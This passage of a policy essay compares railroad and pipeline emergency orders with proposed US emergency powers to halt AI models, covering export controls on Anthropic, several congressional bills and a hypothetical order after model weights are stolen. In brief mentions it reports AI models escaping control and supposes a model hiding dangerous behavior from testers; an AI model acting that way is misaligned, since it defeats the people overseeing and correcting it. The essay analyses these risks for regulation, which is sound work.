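The order took effect on October 2, a week after the last fire. Train crews had to report every defect, and SEPTA had to remove a car from service "in case of doubt". Engineers had five minutes to report weak braking, sluggish acceleration or other unusual behavior. SEPTA also had to brief all its mechanical and transportation employees on the five incidents and give each employee a written notice in person.

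Within a week, SEPTA had to submit a schedule for inspecting the whole Silverliner IV fleet and take the first group of cars out of service. It also had to begin daily random audits of repair work, covering more than one shift. Within 30 days, it had to finish the inspections and fit every car with circuits, at all critical locations, that would shut off power if the equipment overheated. It also had to update its repair manuals, parts lists and training.

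To meet the deadline, SEPTA would have had to fully inspect an average of seven or eight cars a day while also installing the new circuits and trying to keep its trains running. FRA evidently realized that this might be too much, since it let SEPTA ask to be excused from actions that were impossible for reasons outside its control. SEPTA could also apply for partial relief if it submitted a written plan for keeping passengers safe in the meantime.

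To get full relief, SEPTA had to certify that it had completed the required work or justify any omissions, and obtain FRA's approval. The alternative was to withdraw all 225 Silverliner IVs. Like Metro-North's staffing rule, this choice makes the order easier to fit within the statute. But withdrawing the cars would have badly hurt service, so in practice SEPTA had little choice but to make the repairs.

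FRA's evidence was strong in most respects. The agency knew which cars had failed, how the mechanics had handled at least two of them, and that SEPTA's own plan had not prevented further incidents. But FRA did not give figures for earlier years, so a reader cannot tell whether five incidents was unusual for the fleet. The order also dates the first fire to February 6 in one place and February 26 in another. Neither problem weakens the case much, since two cars had burned beyond repair and the same kind of fire in a tunnel could have been far worse.

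An industry-wide order would have added little here. Other railroads could learn from the ignored warning light, but most of the requirements concerned one fleet of old cars and the people who maintained it.

### Buckeye and corrective action orders for pipelines

PHMSA usually responds to a dangerous pipeline with a corrective action order under section 60112 of the pipeline safety law. The order can require the operator to test, repair or replace pipe, or to restrict or stop the pipeline's use. If PHMSA issues the order without first holding a hearing, it must offer a hearing as soon as practicable.

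Buckeye, which transports gasoline and other fuels by pipeline, had a gasoline release on September 5, 2024. PHMSA issued a corrective action order on September 13 and amended it in November. A hearing was due in January 2025.

These orders often require the operator to keep the pressure below a set limit, commonly 80 percent of the pressure when the pipe failed. The operator must also send the failed section to a laboratory, investigate the cause, and propose further tests and repairs for PHMSA to approve. The pressure limit can make the line safer before anyone knows why it failed. If a pipe burst at 1,000 pounds per square inch, for example, an 80 percent limit would be 800. Any weak spots elsewhere that survived the same pressure would have withstood 1.25 times the new limit, although corrosion or growing cracks could reduce that margin over time.

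This approach works well for a single line because PHMSA can start with a simple precaution and add detail as the test results arrive. It would be harder with an order to the whole industry, because PHMSA could not sensibly set every operator's pressure limit from one company's accident and would have to review hundreds of plans.

But the hearing came more than 15 weeks after the order, even if it was held on January 1. When PHMSA issues an emergency order to many operators, a company that petitions for review should normally get a decision within 30 days. Buckeye may not have minded the wait, since an operator still testing its pipe may prefer to negotiate before arguing its case. Still, there is no good reason for a company to wait longer for a review because PHMSA has singled it out. If anything, a prompt hearing is more important when an order blames one firm for a hazard.

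### Advisories after East Palestine

FRA can also decide not to issue an emergency order to anyone, even after a serious accident. On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Three days later, officials released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because they feared an explosion.

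Railroads use trackside detectors to find hot bearings, but federal rules did not require the detectors or set a temperature at which a train had to stop. FRA responded with safety advisories. In the one most closely related to the accident, it urged railroads to review how they used and maintained the detectors, including the temperatures that prompted them to act.

As with Lac-Mégantic, a disaster at one company had exposed a gap in the rules for the whole industry. FRA could have issued an order prohibiting trains from continuing after a detector reading above a certain temperature. It may have held back because it did not yet know the right temperature. A limit set too high would let trains with failing bearings keep moving, and one set too low would stop many trains unnecessarily. FRA could also expect railroads to make some changes voluntarily while the accident was receiving so much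 attention.

These are reasonable arguments for a short delay, but weaker ones for relying on advisories indefinitely. FRA's 2005 advisory on switches did not prevent serious accidents for long, and an advisory on hot bearings could easily fail the same way once the public lost interest.

### How the two kinds of order compare

Single-firm orders were generally faster, as one would expect. The table shows how long the agencies took to act after the most recent accident or incident that prompted each order. It leaves out the 1972 order on freight cars, which followed inspections.

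| Order | Firms bound | Days from the latest incident |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Order 20, passengers in the leading car (1996) | Passenger railroads | 4 |
| Emergency Order 24, switches (2005) | All railroads with affected track | 34 |
| Emergency Order 28, unattended trains (2013) | All railroads | 27 |
| Emergency Order 29, speed on curves (2013) | Metro-North | 5 |
| Crude oil testing (February 2014) | Shippers and carriers of crude oil by rail | 57 |
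| Oil-train notices (May 2014) | Railroads with large Bakken oil trains | 7 |
| Emergency Order 30, oil-train speeds (2015) | Railroads with large trains of flammable liquid | 43 |
| Emergency Order 31, speed on curves (2015) | Amtrak | 9 |
| Corrective action order (2024) | Buckeye | 8 |
| Railcar fires (2025) | SEPTA | 7 |

The median time was about 30 days for the industry-wide orders and 7.5 days for the others. But the fastest order was industry-wide, and another industry-wide order took only a week, so regulators can bind many firms quickly. The figures also make the SEPTA order look faster than it was, since it came nearly eight months after the first fire. The comparison is rough because it covers only ten orders, which followed very different accidents.

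The difference in compliance deadlines may matter more. Metro-North had to put a second person in the cab immediately, while railroads had about a month to comply fully with the orders on switches and unattended trains. Hundreds of companies need time to learn about an order, work out whether it applies to them and train their staff. A single operator can begin the same day, and Amtrak began before the order was issued.

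FRA could also supervise a single firm much more closely than a whole industry. It required Metro-North and Amtrak to get its approval for their signal plans, and SEPTA for its inspection schedule. It had declined to require this of the hundreds of railroads under Emergency Order 28. An industry-wide order therefore works best when its main requirement is simple enough to follow without an agency's approval, such as a speed limit or a second person in the cab.

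The two kinds of order also require different evidence. For a single-firm order, the agency has to show that one company's equipment or conduct is dangerous, and it may have visited the site and seen the records. For an industry-wide order, it also has to explain why companies that have had no accident are likely to have the same problem. This added burden has the advantage of making the agency ask how far the problem extends. FRA did not have to answer that question to bind Metro-North in 2013, and it does not seem to have pursued it very far.

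If FRA wrongly binds a whole industry, hundreds of firms may spend money on a danger they do not have, though special approval can limit the waste. When it wrongly binds only one firm, the others save that money but the danger remains, and people may not discover the mistake until the next accident. A narrow order is therefore most attractive when the cause is peculiar to one firm, as it was with SEPTA's maintenance, and risky when that firm was just the first to suffer from a common weakness.

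An agency can apply some requirements to a whole industry and others to a single operator. In 2013 FRA could have ordered all passenger railroads to find curves with large drops in the speed limit and put a second person in the cab there, while requiring only Metro-North to submit a signal plan for approval. The other railroads would have had to survey their curves and provide some extra staffing, and FRA could have exempted those that already enforced the limits. FRA had used a similar mix of commands and requests in its 1972 order on cracked freight cars.

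## Emergency powers over AI models in 2026

As of December 2026, no US law gives an agency emergency powers over AI developers like those DOT has over railroads and pipeline operators. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its models at short notice. It used export controls, which normally restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, and applied them only to Anthropic. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would let the government halt a dangerous model, but under the most detailed one, the government would also act against one developer at a time.

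### The export controls on Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill with computer security made it potentially useful to hackers. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

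Ten days later, Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic probably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreigners, and export rules generally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

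Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a license for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and it can do so by writing to a single company. It does not have to find that harm is imminent or hold a hearing first. Commerce does not appear to have published its June order or the finding behind it, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was or whether a narrower restriction would have been enough. By contrast, FRA's 2013 order to Metro-North explained what was wrong with the signals and how the railroad could fix them.

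Anthropic also had less protection than a railroad would. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can apply for a license, and it may be able to appeal within the department or bring a constitutional claim. But it has no right to a formal hearing on the restriction, and the government has no deadline for justifying keeping it in place.

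### How the controls affected OpenAI

The June controls did not bind OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. But on June 26 the company said that, at the government's request, it was limiting its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and telling the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

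OpenAI seems to have been legally free to refuse. But it had just watched the government take a rival's best models off the market, and the Center for American Progress called the action against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every future model. We cannot know whether OpenAI would have agreed anyway. Still, the episode suggests that an action against one firm can influence others when there are only a few and they watch each other closely, though FRA's order to Metro-North had less effect on Amtrak.

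Commerce could have written an export control that covered the whole industry. In January 2025 it published a rule restricting exports of the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models, whichever company made them. It abandoned the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. Commerce may have singled out Anthropic in June 2026 because no other company had a model as dangerous as Mythos, which would be a good reason to restrict only one company. But GPT-5.6 was ready two weeks later, and the government evidently worried about that model too.

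The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the Center for American Progress, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who could read it. More recently, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This demand is addressed to the whole industry, but the report did not mention a legal basis or a penalty for missing the deadline.

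### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan led the first of the three main bills now before Congress. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Her version keeps a power to block dangerous models, but the procedures described here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

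Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's development, its release to customers or its use inside the company. It could also allow these activities only with certain safeguards. For example, a developer could keep selling a model only if the model blocked certain requests. FRA set a similar condition when it let Metro-North run trains through sharp curves only with a second person at the controls.

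The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. This threshold is higher than in the transport statutes, which set no minimum number of casualties. Lac-Mégantic killed 47 people, so a model that could cause a disaster only that large might not qualify.

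The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require the harm to be close. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years could present a material risk today. DOT's test for an imminent hazard, by contrast, depends on when the harm is likely to occur. A court might read "imminent" more strictly than the definition suggests, and a developer would certainly argue that it should.

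The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both steps by explaining in writing that the risk was too urgent. The process would then run as follows:

1. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing.
2. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
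3. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision, or 45 days after it began, whichever comes first.
4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings.

If a developer requested a hearing on day 3, the decision would be due by day 33 and the provisional order would lapse by day 40. These deadlines are stricter than those in transport law, which an official can bypass with a written finding. Here the Secretary could not issue a final order until the hearing was decided, and could not issue another provisional order unless the facts had materially changed.

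The weak point is limited access to the courts. A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, unless it argued that the statute itself or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never decide whether it had been justified. These limits may satisfy due process under *Hodel*, but they would be harder to defend if a court treated a model's output as speech, because the government usually has to offer prompt court review when it stops speech in advance.

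After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The fine for each violation would be up to $10 million per day, about 95 times the maximum under FRA's 2015 orders. A willful violation could be punished by up to 10 years in prison.

### Why the bill does not allow an industry-wide order

Each order under section 8 must identify the developer and the models it covers. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them evade the order. It can extend to modified versions of a covered model and to later models trained largely on that model's outputs. But it cannot bind an unnamed class, such as every developer whose model can do the same dangerous thing. Under federal law, singular words usually include the plural, so a court might allow one order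 to name several developers. The Secretary would still need evidence about each of their models.

This may matter less than it would for railroads, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and the Secretary could send each of them an order on the same day. But the Secretary may know of a problem at only one of them. Suppose a developer discovers that a common training method makes its model hide dangerous behavior from testers. Other developers may be using the same method, but the Secretary could not order them to check without enough evidence against their own models.

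The bill also does little to warn rival developers. The Secretary would have to send a provisional order to congressional committees within three days, but would have to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. Rivals might wait more than a month to learn what had gone wrong. A detailed public order could show attackers how to misuse a model, but the bill could let the Secretary remove sensitive details from provisional orders, as it already does for final ones.

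Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to follow these procedures to repeat its June action on that ground. It might still use export controls for another reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign military, and the two reasons could be hard to separate. The clause would also prevent an agency from basing an industry-wide emergency order on an older law, unless that law expressly referred to section 8.

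### Licensing and halting orders in the newer bills

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The government would not need an emergency to block a new model, and the rule would bind all developers and put the burden of delay on them from the start. But a licensing rule alone does little about a danger that appears after approval.

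The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, combines standing rules with an emergency power. Jacobs described this power as "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement promised due process but did not explain who would review a halt or how long it could last.

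Under this draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce, could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. These limits come closest to an industry-wide restriction of anything in the three bills, but they are not an emergency measure.

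The emergency power would start almost as soon as the Act became law, while most of the other provisions would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. The delay would also weaken the emergency power, because during those 18 months the Secretary of Commerce might have the authority to halt a dangerous model but no evaluators in place to detect the danger.

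None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. After that, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Two other proposals

On July 23, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped in what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident.

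The bill would also require companies to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This requirement is a useful addition to any emergency power. A railroad can obey an order to stop a train because trains have brakes, but a developer may have thousands of copies of a model running in different places, some under other companies' control.

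Anthropic privately offered Congress its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

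A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Before 2005, going to court first was usually too slow for hazardous cargo. The delay might matter less for a model that a company runs on its own servers, since a judge could still stop it a week later. But if the developer published the weights in the meantime, nobody could recall them.

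The main actions and proposals compare as follows.

| | What justifies stopping a model | Who decides | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | National security or foreign policy | Commerce Department | No prior hearing and no fixed end date |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Before a hearing if urgent; up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods |
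| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | New regulator in Commerce | Developer must obtain approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Serious and immediate danger | Secretary of Commerce | Emergency halts available almost as soon as the Act passes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Possible catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | Order to slow, suspend or shut down a model |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the same casualty or damage figures | Judge in Washington, DC | Evaluators report the risk to Commerce within 72 hours |

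### State laws

No state appears to have empowered its officials to halt a model before a hearing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Such a ban relies on developers to judge their own models, and the state can usually act only by suing afterwards. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

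SB 53 has still influenced the federal proposals, which use the same figures as its definition of catastrophic risk, 50 people and $1 billion. In SB 53, those figures determine which dangers a developer must plan for and report. Congress may not want to reuse them to decide when the government can stop a model. Setting the threshold too high in a reporting law Leaves the public knowing less about smaller risks, but in an emergency law the government may be unable to act while people are being harmed.

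The single-incident requirement makes the threshold even harder to reach. It is in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, but the earlier discussion draft did not have it, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares that draft with the state laws. A model that helped criminals carry out a hundred separate cyberattacks, each costing $50 million, would cause $5 billion in damage without any one attack reaching the threshold.

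The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says the clause was aimed at laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The clause did not list emergency halts, so a state might have been able to create its own power to order them. Since then, opinion in Congress has moved toward the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws. But none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws.

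### Arguments over abuse and the threshold

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main worry is favoritism, because a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one, or give one political party early access before an election. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, which made its motives harder to trust. The think tank wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

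An industry-wide order would reduce this danger, because the government would have to apply the same terms to friends and enemies. But an official could still set a threshold that only one company's model exceeded, much as FRA's 1972 order mostly affected Penn Central. A published explanation of the threshold would make this easier to detect.

Others worry that any such power will slow American companies down. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could hand Chinese developers a victory, since a US order cannot stop them from selling competing models. The interruptions lasted 19 days for Anthropic's two models and 12 days for the broad launch of GPT-5.6. Delays that short seem unlikely to change who leads in AI, though repeated or unpredictable ones might.

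AI safety advocates objected to Anthropic's draft for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The draft would also make Commerce the only agency able to stop such a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies" but promised to revise the draft after the backlash, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

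The criticism is persuasive, and part of it also applies to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim considers much stronger. That bill would also replace a broad power with a narrower one, at least where the government's reason is an imminent catastrophe. Commerce did not have to predict 50 casualties before it restricted Mythos. But it published no finding when it used the broad power, and there was little chance of review. A narrower power whose use an agency has to explain may be preferable if the threshold is low enough to meet in practice.

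That depends partly on how well anyone can measure the danger. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, said that AI is "hard to measure" and changes faster than the law, according to Capitol Releases. He was arguing for independent evaluators, but the same problem affects emergency orders. FRA could count cracked freight cars, while a Secretary of Commerce would have to estimate what people might do with a model, or what the model might do by itself. The July text sensibly allows a provisional order before a technical assessment is ready, then requires written findings for a final one.

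## Applying an industry-wide emergency order to AI developers

Writers who compare AI regulation with transport regulation usually choose aviation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the United States should base AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. *Certified Safe*, a proposal for approving models before developers train them, borrows from the FAA's certification of new aircraft types. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI" that would create long queues, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

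These comparisons are mostly about permission to release a product, whereas an emergency order usually deals with something already in use. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* comes closer because it would let the government step in when "an imminent threat outruns the standards in force", subject to prompt court review. But nobody appears to have used FRA's or PHMSA's emergency orders as a model for AI, so the order below is invented, and the judgments about how well it would work are inferred from what happened in transport.

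### A hypothetical order on stolen model weights

Suppose in March 2027 a developer called Firm A discovers that outsiders have copied the weights of its best model. Developers train and run models on clusters, which are thousands of chips working together, and a management program decides which jobs run on which chips. The thieves used a flaw in that program to give themselves administrator access, then downloaded the weights. Firms B, C and D use the same program, while Firm E wrote its own. The program's maker has a partial fix ready and expects to finish a full one in three weeks.

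The Commerce Department could not issue an industry-wide emergency order today, so suppose also that Congress has given it a power like the one PHMSA has over pipelines, with the same definition of an imminent hazard.

Commerce could establish most of the facts quickly. Engineers at CAISI, its testing body, could reproduce the flaw on a test system, and the program's maker could supply a list of customers. To show that waiting would be dangerous, Commerce might estimate that each of the three other firms has a 10 percent chance per month of a similar theft. The chance of at least one more theft would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, in the first month and about 85 percent over a six-month proceeding. (This treats the firms' risks as independent, which is doubtful if the same thieves are trying all three.)

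Showing serious harm is harder, because a stolen file does not injure anyone until somebody uses it. Developers reduce misuse partly by filtering requests and watching for suspicious customers, and a thief with a private copy can avoid both. The theft probably creates a "substantial endangerment" to health if tests show that the model, without its filters, could help an unskilled hacker shut down a hospital, but probably not if the model can do little that a freely available one cannot. Commerce would therefore need some evidence about each firm's models, even though the flaw is the same everywhere.

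The main terms might be as follows.

| | Hypothetical order | Closest transport precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who controls a cluster that runs the affected program and holds the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Emergency Order 24 (2005), which covered every railroad with a certain kind of switch |
| Immediate restriction | After 48 hours, no such cluster may be connected to an outside network without the partial fix | Emergency Order 1 (1972), which kept freight cars out of service until they passed inspection |
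| Search for other thefts | Each firm checks its access records and reports what it finds within five days | FRA's request in 1972 that owners inspect other types of car |
| Written plan | Within ten days, each firm lists the clusters it will keep using before the full repair, with a safety justification for each, and Commerce approves or rejects the plan | Emergency Order 28 (2013), though FRA did not approve plans |
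| Special approval | A firm may use another method that protects the weights at least as well | Emergency Orders 24 and 28 |
| Review | A firm may petition at any time and have a formal hearing. The order lapses after 30 days without a decision, unless Commerce finds in writing that the hazard continues | PHMSA's pipeline procedures |
| End | The order ends for each firm when it certifies the full repair, and for everyone after one year unless Commerce has proposed a regulation | PHMSA's 365-day check, made stricter |

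Commerce delivers the order to the firms on March 10. Firms A, B and C install the partial fix within two days. The fix would interrupt a large training run at Firm D, so the firm asks for special approval to finish the run with the cluster disconnected from outside networks. Commerce agrees the next day. On day 5, Firm C reports signs of a second break-in. On day 12, Firm B petitions for review, arguing that its cluster was never exposed, and Commerce has until day 42 to decide. The full repair arrives on day 21, and by day 35 all four firms have certified that they installed it, so the order ends before Commerce rules on Firm B's petition.

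A 30-day review is fairly quick for a railroad but slow for software. Firm B never got a decision, and if it was right, it did five weeks of unnecessary work. Its best protection would have been special approval, which took Firm D one day. A law granting emergency powers over AI should probably set a deadline for answering special approval requests, perhaps three days, as well as one for formal petitions.

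The one-year limit would matter more if Commerce decided that this whole category of software was unsafe and wanted developers to keep their weights on isolated machines permanently. Unlike PHMSA, Commerce would have to publish a proposed regulation by the deadline or lose the order. If officials were slow, a useful protection could lapse, though they could issue a new order if they could still show an imminent hazard. A year is a long time in AI, and six months might be better.

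Developers already want to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable property. The maker of the program would warn its customers, and most of them would install the fix without an order, so a safety advisory might be enough. But the order would also make the firms look for earlier thefts and tell the government what they found, and it would stop Firm D from leaving its cluster exposed until the training run ended. Strangers may suffer most of the harm from a stolen model, so a developer's own interests may not lead it to act fast enough.

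### Defining the class

An emergency order could take its definition of a frontier developer from current state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The same figures appear in New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and in a legislative draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

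Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a computing threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵ operations. To be covered, a developer would also need more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. The spending test is a good idea because a well-funded company could train a dangerous model before it had much revenue.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may eventually need less of it to train dangerous models, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act already defines frontier models by their capabilities, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Capabilities are a better guide to danger, but someone has to test a model to determine whether it meets the definition. In an emergency,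 a company needs to know within hours whether an order applies to it. It can check almost immediately which program runs its cluster, and it should know roughly how much computing power it used.

California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to these definitions every year. The agency must consider how easily companies can tell in advance whether the law covers them, and must also consider whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations matter at least as much for an emergency order.

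The hypothetical order applies to developers mainly because they use the flawed program, which is the practice that creates the danger. The computing threshold only narrows this class. Without the threshold, the order could bind universities and small companies that use the program but have no model worth stealing. However, the threshold also excludes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which might be nearly as capable as one just above it. Commerce could ask the owners of such models to follow the order voluntarily. Using a threshold that legislators chose earlier also guards against favoritism.

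The order covers both whoever trained the model and whoever controls the cluster, because a cloud company may store another firm's weights. This is broader than the state laws in California and New York. Those laws impose duties only on developers, though California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that provide computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws.

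### What would replace FRA's inspection records

FRA inspectors can check freight cars for cracks themselves, but no US agency has inspectors with similar access to AI developers. The government would therefore depend mainly on what developers report, and the state reporting laws have a serious gap.

The theft from Firm A would probably not be reportable in California. Developers there must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and nobody has been hurt yet. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet this definition. New York's amended law and the Illinois draft set a 72-hour deadline but put the same condition on theft.

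New York's original text, published by the New York State Senate, counted the theft, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights, even without an injury, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that replaced this definition, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original wording would be much more useful for an emergency order, whose purpose is to act before anyone dies.

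The European Union's rules are better on this point. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers that sign it to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights by outsiders, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The first report must describe the chain of events, but the root cause analysis can follow in updates due at least every four weeks. A regulator might learn about the theft in five days but not learn which program was at fault until a month later, when the full repair in the hypothetical example would already be available.

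The code also requires developers to update their risk reports if an incident or near miss involving "a similar model" materially undermines their case that their own model's risks are acceptable. The EU's AI Office receives these updates and could notice if several companies shared a concern. This is perhaps the closest existing substitute for FRA's records. But a developer can respond to a rival's near miss only if it hears about it, signing the code is voluntary, and the reports go to the EU rather than the US government.

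California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the reporting form described in the law covers only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It has no field for the suppliers or software involved, so two companies could report thefts through the same program without anyone noticing the connection. California will publish an annual summary starting in 2027, but it will be anonymous and combine all the incidents, so it will be little help to a rival that needs to know about an incident right away.

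The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical incidents within 24 hours, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A short deadline is useful only if the definition covers the right incidents. I think two changes would matter more than speed:

- making the theft of a frontier model's weights reportable even if nobody has been hurt
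- requiring each developer to give the government a confidential list of its most important software and computing suppliers

With such a list, Commerce could learn within an hour of the first theft who else was exposed.

Employees are another possible source. California protects workers who assess critical safety risks if they tell a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer at Firm C could therefore report the flaw even if the company didn't, though the government can't count on anyone doing so.

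Government testing would be more dependable, but it needs money and access. In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models reliably. But checking whether four clusters run a certain program is far easier than measuring what a model can do, so even a small agency could do that.

In 1972 FRA had to judge a whole fleet of freight cars from samples, but there are only five frontier developers, so Commerce could ask each one whether it uses the program. It would be harder to show that they share a dangerous training method, because each company would use its own version and might regard the details as a trade secret.

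### An order to five firms

Emergency Order 28 applied to 655 railroads, more than most people could have named. An order to every frontier developer would apply to what one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors called "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, as Ripon Advance reported, and anyone who follows the industry could list them. If only four of them use the affected program, the order would effectively identify those four even without naming them.

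The argument that the Constitution does not require individual hearings is therefore weaker than it was for railroads, but more procedure is also practical. FRA could not have called hundreds of railroads before issuing an order, whereas Commerce could get five companies on one call, explain what it planned to do and hear objections that afternoon. The delay of a few hours would rarely matter much.

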